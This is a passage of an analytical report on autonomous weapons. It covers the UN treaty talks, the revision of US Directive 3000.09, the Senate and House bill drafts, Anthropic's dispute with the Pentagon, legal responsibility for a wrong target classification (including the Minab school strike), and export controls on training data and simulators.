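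Russia goes further in its objection, maintaining that the existing law of war fully covers these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control the weapons but would let each state decide how. It also argues that autonomous weapons can make it easier to comply with the law of war, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It raised procedural objections at the conference as well.

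Supporters of a treaty answer that governments didn't write the existing law with automated targeting in mind. In the case of the Army's munition, that law already forbids an attack on a civilian bus and requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target. But it doesn't specify how long a commander may rely on a check of the area made before launching a weapon that will choose its own target there. A treaty could fill that gap by setting a maximum search time. States could also agree on a voluntary limit, perhaps sooner, but a government that ignored it wouldn't be breaking the law.

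Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025, 42 states declared the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 during the November conference. Its announcement is titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to Jurist the count covers states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Because the figures measure different degrees of commitment, the rise from 70 to 98 doesn't mean that 28 states changed their positions in two months.

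The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate diluted. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, since it covers the instrument itself and not only elements of one. But opponents of a binding text gave up very little, since they can refuse consensus again when the drafting ends.

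Treaty supporters could try to negotiate in another forum, without the states that object. South Africa, India and South Korea all warned in September against splitting the work among several forums. A treaty without the main military powers might be stricter, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use such weapons on a large scale.

### The order to revise the American directive

The American formula may change before the UN group has drafted anything. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on AI in national security. In it, he ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the aims are to keep up with rapidly changing AI and adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities."

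Those purposes don't determine how much human judgement the new directive should require. Using a munition that searches on its own for two hours on a commander's orders is arguably as consistent with the chain of command as using one that needs approval before each attack.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision of its 2023 directive by early December 2026, so that directive remains the public standard. Congress may learn of changes before the public does, because a law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. Later laws require the Pentagon to report annually on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to give written notice within 30 days whenever it waives the directive's review.

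Officials have given conflicting signs of what the revision will contain. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth put speed first, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that a defence official had promised a human would always be "in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official said Directive 3000.09 already takes this position.

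The official's promise to keep a person "in the loop" is misleading if the phrase has its usual meaning, that a person must approve each attack. The directive allows weapons that attack without such approval once senior officials have reviewed them. If the official meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon, the promise adds nothing to the current rule.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would move too fast and make killing easier by taking people out of the decision. Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried that any policy could be out of date within six months, a problem the yearly review might ease. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, was less concerned about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought it could be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in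 decisions about force. A statute would last longer than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

### What the Senate and House proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up that idea in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on June 10. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a list of controls that weapons must have. The Arms Control Association summarised the list, which gives these results for the Army's munition:

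| Control in the Senate draft | Munition with no radio link |
|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the weapon | Fails |
| There is a way to intervene or end the operation | Passes only if a timer counts |
| A fail-safe allows manual control | Fails |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Fails after launch |
| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | Fails if the only copy is on board when it explodes |
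| The system complies with the law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Depends on the attack |

On a literal reading, the Senate's list would therefore rule out a weapon that the current directive allows. Adding a radio might satisfy most of the list, because it concerns what the system makes possible. The same munition could then meet those requirements and still be beyond anyone's control wherever the enemy jams the signal. To close this gap, Congress would have to specify what the weapon must do when the link fails, such as break off the attack.

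NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgement should look like. The criticism is fair even though the list is detailed, because a stop button and a live picture make control possible but don't guarantee the operator enough time or training to recognise a wrong target.

The Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, though it would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also put the directive's review process into law. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft doesn't address the existing waiver for urgent military needs, so it is unclear whether officials could still skip the review.

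The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on June 5, leaves much more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, compared with the president's 90 days. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and terminates each use of force. This would make it easier to find the responsible officer after a mistake. But the Pentagon could make an officer responsible for terminating an attack by the linkless munition even though that officer had no means of doing so. The Senate's list is better on this point because it also requires that the officer have the means to terminate the attack.

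Neither committee's version is law. The Senate's controls will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the final act that Congress passes based on the December compromise text.

### When a supplier sets the limits

Companies that sell AI to the military can also try to limit its use. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion.

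The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

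A supplier may ask for limits, but the government can refuse them and, under the appeals ruling, treat the supplier as a security risk. The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on software that a company could alter or withhold during a war. Elected governments also have a stronger claim than companies to decide how an army fights.

A supplier may know better than the buyer where its software fails. If a company has tested a classifier only with an operator approving each target, it has good technical grounds for objecting to its use without that approval, even where such use would be lawful. The Pentagon could accept a requirement for operator approval as part of the product's specification without letting the company set defence policy.

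Contract terms would be a weak safeguard because they bind only the two parties. An army that dislikes one company's conditions can look for another company that sells similar software without them.

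## Who answers for a wrong classification

A drone flies along a road, and its target classifier labels a civilian bus "troop carrier" with a confidence score of 0.9. The drone destroys the bus and kills 20 passengers. In one version, an operator approved the target after watching the video for a few seconds. In the other, the drone was searching by itself within an area and time limit that a commander had set.

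When a drone kills people because of a wrong classification, the operator, the commander, the official who approved the weapon, the company that built the classifier and the state that used it might each have to answer for the deaths. The law applies a different test to each, and most depend on what someone knew, or should have known, before the strike.

### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. The operator would have to mean to hit civilians, or be aware that the attack would do so in the ordinary course of events. An operator who believed a system that mislabelled a bus as a military target did not know that it was a bus. A mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires, even if the mistake is unreasonable.

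Additional Protocol I sets a slightly lower standard of fault. Its gravest offences include "wilfully" attacking civilians, and in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. An operator who noticed luggage on the roof, thought the vehicle might well be a bus and approved the attack anyway was reckless, while one who trusted the label and barely looked was negligent. Automation bias makes negligence the more likely of the two. A recording of the screen would help a court tell them apart, as would radio traffic in which the operator told a colleague that the vehicle looked odd.

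Armed forces can punish carelessness under their own disciplinary law. In October 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. US Central Command reported in 2016 that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. It did not find a war crime, because none of them knew they were attacking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. An operator who carelessly approved the bus as a target could expect similar treatment.

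If the drone was searching by itself, nobody approved the bus as a target, so an inquiry would have to focus on the people who launched the drone and set its limits.

### The commander

Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must answer for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or should have known from the information they had, that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it, and they didn't take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it.

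An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, applies these two provisions to strikes recommended by software. In its hypothetical case, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise an attack that an ally's model has recommended with a score of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander neither built nor reviewed the model. According to the article, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet explain what standard applies.

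Command responsibility fits the bus case badly because it depends on a breach by a subordinate, and software isn't a subordinate. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The doctrine would fit better if the commander knew that operators were approving alarms they had real doubts about and didn't stop them.

The commander has a direct duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. Courts and investigators compare the decision with what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. If the model classified a bus as a troop carrier, a bus timetable for that road would be strong evidence against the commander, as would a report from the previous week that the same model had made the same mistake. But failing to take precautions isn't automatically a war crime, so the commander might be removed from command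 without having committed an offence that the International Criminal Court could try.

### The approving official

Negligence is the natural test for the officials who approved the drone. They were negligent if they had a duty of care, did less than a careful official would have done, and thereby caused the deaths. The main evidence is the file they had when they approved it. If the file showed that the classifier mistook one bus in 50 for a troop carrier, and they approved the drone for busy roads, the case against them would be strong. If the tests had included no buses, an inquiry would have to decide whether a careful official would have noticed the omission.

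There may be no senior reviewer to answer for a wrong classification, because Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous drones from senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the directive had not yet required a senior review of any weapon. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic cite that statement in their review of the 2023 directive and add that it is unclear who decides whether a weapon needs senior review. An inquiry into the bus would first have to establish who made that decision.

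The two groups also point to a change in the directive's definition of an "unintended engagement". The 2012 version covered any use of force that damaged people or objects the operators hadn't meant to target. The 2023 version covers force used "against" such people or objects. If a drone attacks a bus by mistake, both definitions apply, but if a bus burns because it was passing a real troop carrier when the drone struck, only the older one does. A Pentagon official told the groups that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Even so, an official could now approve a drone whose tests counted only attacks on the wrong target, and claim to have followed the directive on unintended engagements.

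Families would get little from suing the official in an American court. Federal law substitutes the United States as the defendant when an employee is sued for something done on the job, and the government keeps its immunity from claims over injuries abroad and combat in wartime. In practice, the negligence test matters mainly for discipline inside the department.

### The developer

A company can usually be sued for a carelessly designed product, but American military suppliers have a special defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A supplier escapes liability for a design defect if it can show three things:

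- The government approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment.
- The equipment met those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

A trained classifier makes the first condition hard to satisfy. Suppose the contract required the model to find 90 percent of troop carriers and set no limit on false alarms. The developer could show that the model met the contract, but not that the government had approved the feature that killed the passengers. The best evidence on the third condition would be the developer's own test results. If its engineers had seen the model confuse buses with troop carriers and left this out of their report, the defence would fail.

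The developer might still win, because courts have also protected suppliers of weapons used in combat. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and the companies behind the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people targeted in an authorised American attack, even when the attack is a mistake. The passengers on the bus would be in the same position. Courts have disagreed about whether this protection covers a contractor that ignored its instructions.

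### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the easy part, since a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their orders. A launch log or a serial number in the wreckage could prove which state a drone belonged to.

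The breach is harder to prove, because a mistaken attack isn't automatically unlawful. If the forces took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the bus was a troop carrier, the state can reasonably argue that it broke no rule. Still, a claimant can combine failings that wouldn't be enough to convict any individual. The testers left out buses, the official didn't notice, and the commander didn't check the timetable. Together, these lapses could show that the state didn't do everything feasible to verify its targets.

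A state that commits a breach owes reparation, but the families can rarely collect it themselves, because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits over what their armies do in war. Their own government has to take up the claim. Iran took its claim over the airliner to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

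### The responsibility-gap argument

All five tests can fail at once. The operator may have made an honest mistake, the commander may have kept within the approved limits, the official may have read a careful test report, the developer may have met its contract, and the state may have taken every feasible precaution. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem a name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument is about learning machines in general:

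1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires them to be able to predict and influence its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and not only on rules its makers wrote.
3. Its makers and users therefore can't fully predict it, even in principle.
4. So for some of the things it does, nobody has the control that responsibility requires.

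Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

The first premise is too strong. A driver who knows that a car's brakes are worn can't predict which corner will cause the crash, but is still to blame for it. The second premise applies most clearly to machines that go on learning in use. A classifier that stops learning before launch gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, though this doesn't make the model easy to understand. Wood and Rebera point out that engineers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone can fully review the previous version.

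Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) turns the gap into an argument against using autonomous weapons:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly be held responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices they couldn't predict.
3. The commander can't fairly be held responsible if the weapon, and not the order, determined the target.
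4. The weapon can't be held responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to be fully blamed for what they do.

The comparison is the weakest part of the argument when applied to today's drones. The third premise assumes a machine whose choices are its own in some meaningful sense. Wood and Rebera deny that machines decide anything, and say that machines only "execute processes". On that view, a commander who releases a drone over a bus route is more like a gunner firing into fog than an officer whose subordinate disobeys. Sparrow's first premise is also open to question. A shell with a faulty fuse can kill civilians without anyone being to blame, yet few people conclude that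 artillery is forbidden. Sparrow could answer that the shell malfunctioned, while the drone attacked whatever it classed as a troop carrier, as its makers built it to do.

### Three replies

The most direct reply is that fielding a weapon known to be unreliable is itself culpable, even if nobody foresaw the attack on this particular bus. Wood and Rebera note that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to be dangerous. This closes much of the responsibility gap, because people could see the error rates and the missing tests before the launch.

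If a weapon's error rate was acceptable and everyone took care, the families of people in civilian vehicles that it wrongly marked as targets have nobody to blame. Suppose thorough tests had shown one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles, and the drones pass 100,000 such vehicles during a campaign. They will raise about ten false alarms on average, with only about a one in 22,000 chance of raising none. The commander is then almost certain that the drones will mark some civilian vehicles as targets, but doesn't know which. That is probably not the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires for a conviction, because courts judge particular attacks, and every commander of a large artillery force is equally sure that some shells will hit the wrong building.

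Another reply is that a state can be liable even when no individual is at fault, so the lack of a guilty person leaves no gap in responsibility. This is right about who should pay, but the state is liable only if it broke a rule. If it took every feasible precaution, the victims' families still have no one to hold liable. A payment from the treasury also does little to identify the people who should have tested the classifier on buses, or to give them a reason to do so next time.

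The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would remove the need to prove a breach. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that autonomous weapons can cause serious violations of the law of war that nobody intended, and that states should be civilly liable for them. Her later article, *War Torts* (2022), extends the idea to all weapons and would make states pay for the harm their military operations cause civilians, whether or not the operations were lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Ordinary law already makes people who engage in some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, pay for the damage even if they were careful.

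This would mean that the families on the bus had to show only that the state's drone hit the bus and that the victims were civilians. They wouldn't need to prove what the operator saw or whether the drone was searching by itself, which the attacking state knows and they don't.

Crootof's proposal would need states to accept it, and the armies that use the most force would have the most to pay. Civil liability gives a state a financial reason to improve the weapon, but a rich state could treat compensation as a running cost and keep flying the same classifier. Some victims also want to be told who was at fault, and a system that pays compensation regardless of fault need not establish that.

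### The records an inquiry needs

Except under a scheme like Crootof's, the outcome depends on what the attacking force recorded. For the bus, five kinds of record matter most:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether this was the version that testers and officials had approved |
| Sensor data | Whether the bus was recognisable, and whether the model makes the same mistake again |
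| Confidence score and threshold | Whether the alarm met the approved threshold, or someone had lowered it |
| Mode | Whether the drone needed a person's approval to attack |
| What the operator saw | Whether the operator could have recognised the bus, and how long they looked |

The records are most useful together. With the stored model and the sensor data, investigators can run the same image through the model again. If it again returns "troop carrier" at 0.9, the fault is in the model, and they can ask why the tests didn't reveal it. If it returns "bus", the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps because the stored model isn't the version that flew.

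The sensor data can't replace a recording of the operator's screen. The drone's camera may have captured a sharp picture of passengers at the windows while the operator saw a compressed, blurry one that arrived three seconds late. Judging the operator by the sharp picture would be unfair.

The Cove's article suggests how soldiers could create some of these records under pressure. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any doubts about where its data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising the strike. A later review would record the same details, along with the checks people made. This would cover two of the five records well, but it leaves out the mode, because the article deals with software that only recommends targets. The article also doesn't explicitly call for a copy of the screen.

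The article also describes a 2024 dispute over an Israeli system called Lavender. The Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that soldiers in Gaza had relied heavily on the system's target lists. Officers reportedly approved some recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and rejected the magazine's figures as baseless. An independent investigator could determine who was right about the timing if the military released a log of when each recommendation appeared and when someone approved it.

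A loitering munition has to send its records before impact, and if jamming has cut the link, only the files from before launch will survive. Those files should at least include the model version, the mode, the threshold and the limits on area and time. The incident repository in the Senate's defence bill would be of little use without these details. An army should also keep a copy of the records with someone outside the unit's chain of command, since the people who hold them may be under investigation.

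### Libya and the unknown mode

In its 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander in eastern Libya. Outside observers could not establish whether the weapons were operating autonomously.

That sentence covers both remotely flown drones and autonomous munitions, so it doesn't show which of them made any particular attack. The panel said the munitions were capable of attacking without a data link, but it did not identify a strike in which one had selected its own target, or name anyone killed that way. The manufacturer's answer, that a human operator carries out the strikes, could be true of a weapon that also has an autonomous mode.

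Investigators need to know whether an operator or the munition chose the targets, because that determines whose knowledge they should examine. If an operator chose them, investigators should ask what that person saw. If the munition did, they should ask who released it, over what area, and what tests that person relied on. Neither finding would prove a crime by itself, because retreating soldiers remain lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

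The panel's task was to monitor an arms embargo, so the presence of a Turkish munition in Libya mattered more than the munition's settings. Evidence that traces a weapon to its supplier may fall far short of what is needed to judge the person who used it.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest known targeting error of 2026 reportedly stemmed from a fault in the target records. On February 28, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children, according to a senators' letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July.

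The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the Tomahawk strike on the school. People briefed on the findings said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed the building to Central Command with a code marking it as a military target. Officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list.

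The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images analysed by Amnesty International. By 2026 the school had its own website, Air Force Times reports, citing Reuters. Someone could therefore have discovered the mistake without any secret source.

Reports differ on why nobody corrected the building's entry in the target database before the Minab school strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst's tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Officials reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence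 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account from CNN's sources, who said that the target-development software carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

Both accounts can be true, since a general alert about old data isn't the same as a note about this school, but responsibility falls differently under each. A note lost between two databases suggests an institutional failure, in which perhaps no individual knew enough to be guilty. An officer who dismissed an alert to save time knowingly took a risk, which could amount to recklessness if the alert was specific enough. An alert attached to thousands of entries would be weaker evidence. Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon in a letter how analysts report doubts about a target and why the military had kept revalidating the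 school.

AI may still have played a part before the missile was launched. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets in Iran. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who said that people were at fault. Their account fits the other reporting, but it was early and anonymous, and it doesn't rule out that software moved an outdated entry up a target list faster than anyone could check it.

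None of these reports suggests that the missile classified the building. An inquiry into the Minab strike therefore needs the history of the database entry, the date of the images it was based on, the name of each person who revalidated it, and a log of the alerts and who dismissed them. The missile's sensor data would add little, because the missile was sent to that building.

So far, the case against the state is stronger than the case against any individual. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the reported findings show a violation of the laws of war and not a "blameless mistake", because the military clearly hadn't taken all feasible precautions. That claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) called for the strike to be investigated as a potential war crime. Proving a war crime would require evidence of what particular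 people knew.

The Pentagon holds most of that evidence. Lawmakers said in the CNN report carried by Egypt Independent that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and that Central Command had kept it since. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The investigation report was still unpublished in mid-October, when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand demanded its release after hearing that officials meant to hold it until after the November elections (*Gillibrand urges release*).

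A UN fact-finding group has opened its own inquiry, according to Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school*, but it can't compel the Pentagon to hand over the database logs. US Central Command's team for civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one, an official told The Intercept (2026). In May, Central Command's commander told senators that 13,629 munitions had been used in the war and that the school strike was the only active civilian casualty investigation.

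## Whether synthetic data and simulation tools are controlled as military goods

Export controls cover files and programs as well as weapons, so a company may need a government licence to export the images or simulator used to develop a target classifier. Whether it does depends less on what a file shows than on who made it, for what purpose and from what information. A set of simulated tank images can therefore be controlled as a military good even if a nearly identical set can be sent almost anywhere without a licence.

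### Three classes and the tests that sort them

A military item is on a state's munitions list, and exporting it requires a licence for almost every destination. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are on a separate list, often with a technical limit such as a sensor's resolution. Whether they need a licence depends on the destination. Items on neither list are generally uncontrolled. The United States classes most of these as EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and a seller can export them without a licence unless the law restricts the buyer, the destination or the use.

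Emailing a file to another country is an export. Under the American arms rules, showing the file to a foreign engineer in the United States is also an export.

Many entries apply only to things that are "specially designed" for a military purpose. The main international munitions list doesn't define the phrase, but American law does. Its definition first covers software made for use in or with a military item, then excludes some of it, such as a program whose developers can show they always meant it for civilian products too. A recognition program written from the start for both farm drones and attack drones could therefore be excluded, but one written only for attack drones would not be, at least until the same program was in ordinary use on farms.

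The American arms rules have a separate test for information, which counts as "technical data" if it is required to design, develop, produce, operate, test or repair a military item. This includes the drawings of a missile's seeker but not a textbook on radar.

Information that anyone can obtain without restriction is generally outside the rules. However, the State Department, which runs the American arms rules, holds that posting controlled data online without permission does not release it from control. It also requires a licence for "defense services", meaning help given to foreigners with developing or using weapons, even when the helper uses only public information. An American engineer who shows a foreign drone maker how to train a tank classifier on public images may therefore need approval, even though neither the images nor the training program would need a licence.

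The last test, military end use, depends on what the buyer will do with an item. It can bring an unlisted item under control because of its destination, but the American and European versions differ a good deal in scope.

### What the international lists cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China, that agree on lists of arms and dual-use items and then apply them through their own laws. Three entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) bear on simulation and training data:

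- **ML14** covers equipment for military training or for simulating military scenarios.
- **ML21** covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed weapons. It also covers software specially designed for military use that models weapon systems or simulates military operations.
- **ML22** covers technology required to develop, produce or operate listed items, apart from public information and basic scientific research.

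ML14 was written with the training of people in mind. Its examples include gunnery trainers, flight simulators and radar target generators. A program that generates images to train a neural network fits ML21 better, but only if its makers designed it for military use. A general radar simulator that can draw a tank, a ship or a bridge probably falls outside ML21.

ML22 is also limited to "required" technology, which means only the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. If a classifier recognises tanks because of one set of radar images, those images could qualify, but the thousands of pictures of empty fields used alongside them probably would not.

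None of the three entries mentions training images or model weights, the internal numbers a model learns. Members agreed further changes in 2025, which Britain planned to adopt in early December 2026. The summary in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) highlights chip-making equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, but does not mention training data.

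Item 16 of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a separate group of 35 states, covers software specially designed for modelling, simulating or integrating the design of large missiles and uncrewed aircraft, or of their main subsystems. The regime defines "specially designed" software as having unique properties that distinguish it for a predetermined purpose. "Large" here means able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. EU and British dual-use law repeats the entry as 9D103.

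A Lancet, with a warhead of a few kilograms and a range of tens of kilometres, is far below that limit. Even for a large cruise missile, the entry covers models of the missile, such as how air flows round it, and not images of its possible targets. A program that feeds artificial scenes to the missile's guidance system to see how it steers is harder to classify. It plausibly falls under Item 16 because its makers designed it to simulate a main subsystem, but displaying tank images in it does not make those images missile software.

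### European and American law

EU countries license military exports themselves, using a shared list. The Council of the European Union's *Common Military List of the European Union* (2025) follows Wassenaar's numbering, so the analysis of ML14, ML21 and ML22 also applies to it. Regulation 2021/821 governs dual-use items. Its list changes slowly for diplomatic reasons. The European Commission (2025) reports that the international export-control groups made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult.

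The military end-use clause in Article 4 of the regulation applies to unlisted items bound for a country under an arms embargo. The exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it that the item is or may be for a military end use. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it and wait for the authorities' decision.

Suppose a European company wants to sell an unlisted image simulator to a drone maker in Myanmar, which is under an EU arms embargo. The regulation defines military end use as building the item into a military product, using "production, test or analytical equipment" to develop or make one, or using unfinished products in an arms factory. A finished classifier would meet the first part of the definition because it would be built into the drone. Simulated images never go on board, so they would have to count as test or production equipment, a term that fits image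 files poorly. The simulator fits somewhat better because engineers use it to develop and test the drone. If the buyer were in a country without an embargo, the military end-use clause wouldn't apply.

The American equivalent is broader, covering any item that "supports or contributes to" developing or producing military goods, which would include training images. But for China it applies only to a list of specified items, while for Russia and Belarus it applies to everything subject to the dual-use rules. Published software and data aren't subject to those rules, so the control doesn't cover free downloads in either case.

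The US munitions list goes further than Wassenaar's on simulation. Its training category includes software "and associated databases" that can be used to model battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of weapons. The software doesn't have to be specially designed for these uses. A library of simulated enemy vehicles built for a missile's test programme could well be an associated database. Read literally, the entry would also cover some commercial war games, so officials have good reason to read it narrowly.

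The State Department revised parts of that list in August 2025 and, in the same notice, invited the public to suggest items to add, remove or reword (Federal Register, 2025). A developer who finds the list unclear on training data can therefore ask for clearer text.

### The American rule of January 2020

The United States has tried once to explicitly control software for training image-recognition networks. On January 6, 2020, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export certain programs that train neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite and aerial pictures. The Office of Space Commerce's *Comments Requested on New Export Licensing Rule Affecting Imagery Analysis Software* explains that the requirement applied to every destination except Canada. Officials judged each application on its merits.

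The rule covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of measured positions that together trace the surface of a landscape or an object. Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) gives the definition and stresses that the software had to have every one of the listed features. In outline, these were:

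1. It gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. It made the positive examples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network on both kinds of example.
4. It then found objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern to that of the positive examples.

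The rule covered only programs with all four features. It didn't apply to a program that trained the network from typed commands, without a graphical interface. It also didn't apply to one that followed the common practice of showing the network each vehicle at many angles instead of rotating all the examples to the same orientation. The rule controlled only the training software, not the images, a simulator that made them, or the finished weights if someone exported those separately.

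Officials had concluded that this software could give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, but they worded the rule narrowly because a loose definition would have caught most of the civilian mapping industry. The resulting rule is easy to design around, so it mainly constrains companies that already sell the exact product described. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020), a law firm's briefing, advised machine-learning experts to send BIS comments on the definitions, the rule's impact and whether similar software was available abroad. Foreign availability matters because controlling American software achieves little if a buyer can download a similar product from another country.

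The control was always temporary because it used 0Y521, a BIS class for items that no existing entry covers. Exporting these items to nearly any country requires a licence, according to BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). An item stays in the class for one year unless BIS extends it, and the government is meant to use that time to persuade other countries to adopt the same control. If the government neither renews the control nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99, the lowest level of control, according to Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020).

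The United States put its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the pandemic then disrupted the group's meetings. BIS (2021) and BIS (2022) each extended the control by a year, for a total of three years. The last known extension ran through January 5, 2023, a date that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* also gives. To extend the control further, the under secretary in charge of BIS would have had to determine that doing so served national security or foreign policy, and publish that determination. No such determination appears to exist, so the rule has almost certainly lapsed, and the software it described is now EAR99 unless another entry covers it.

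### China's draft of October 2026

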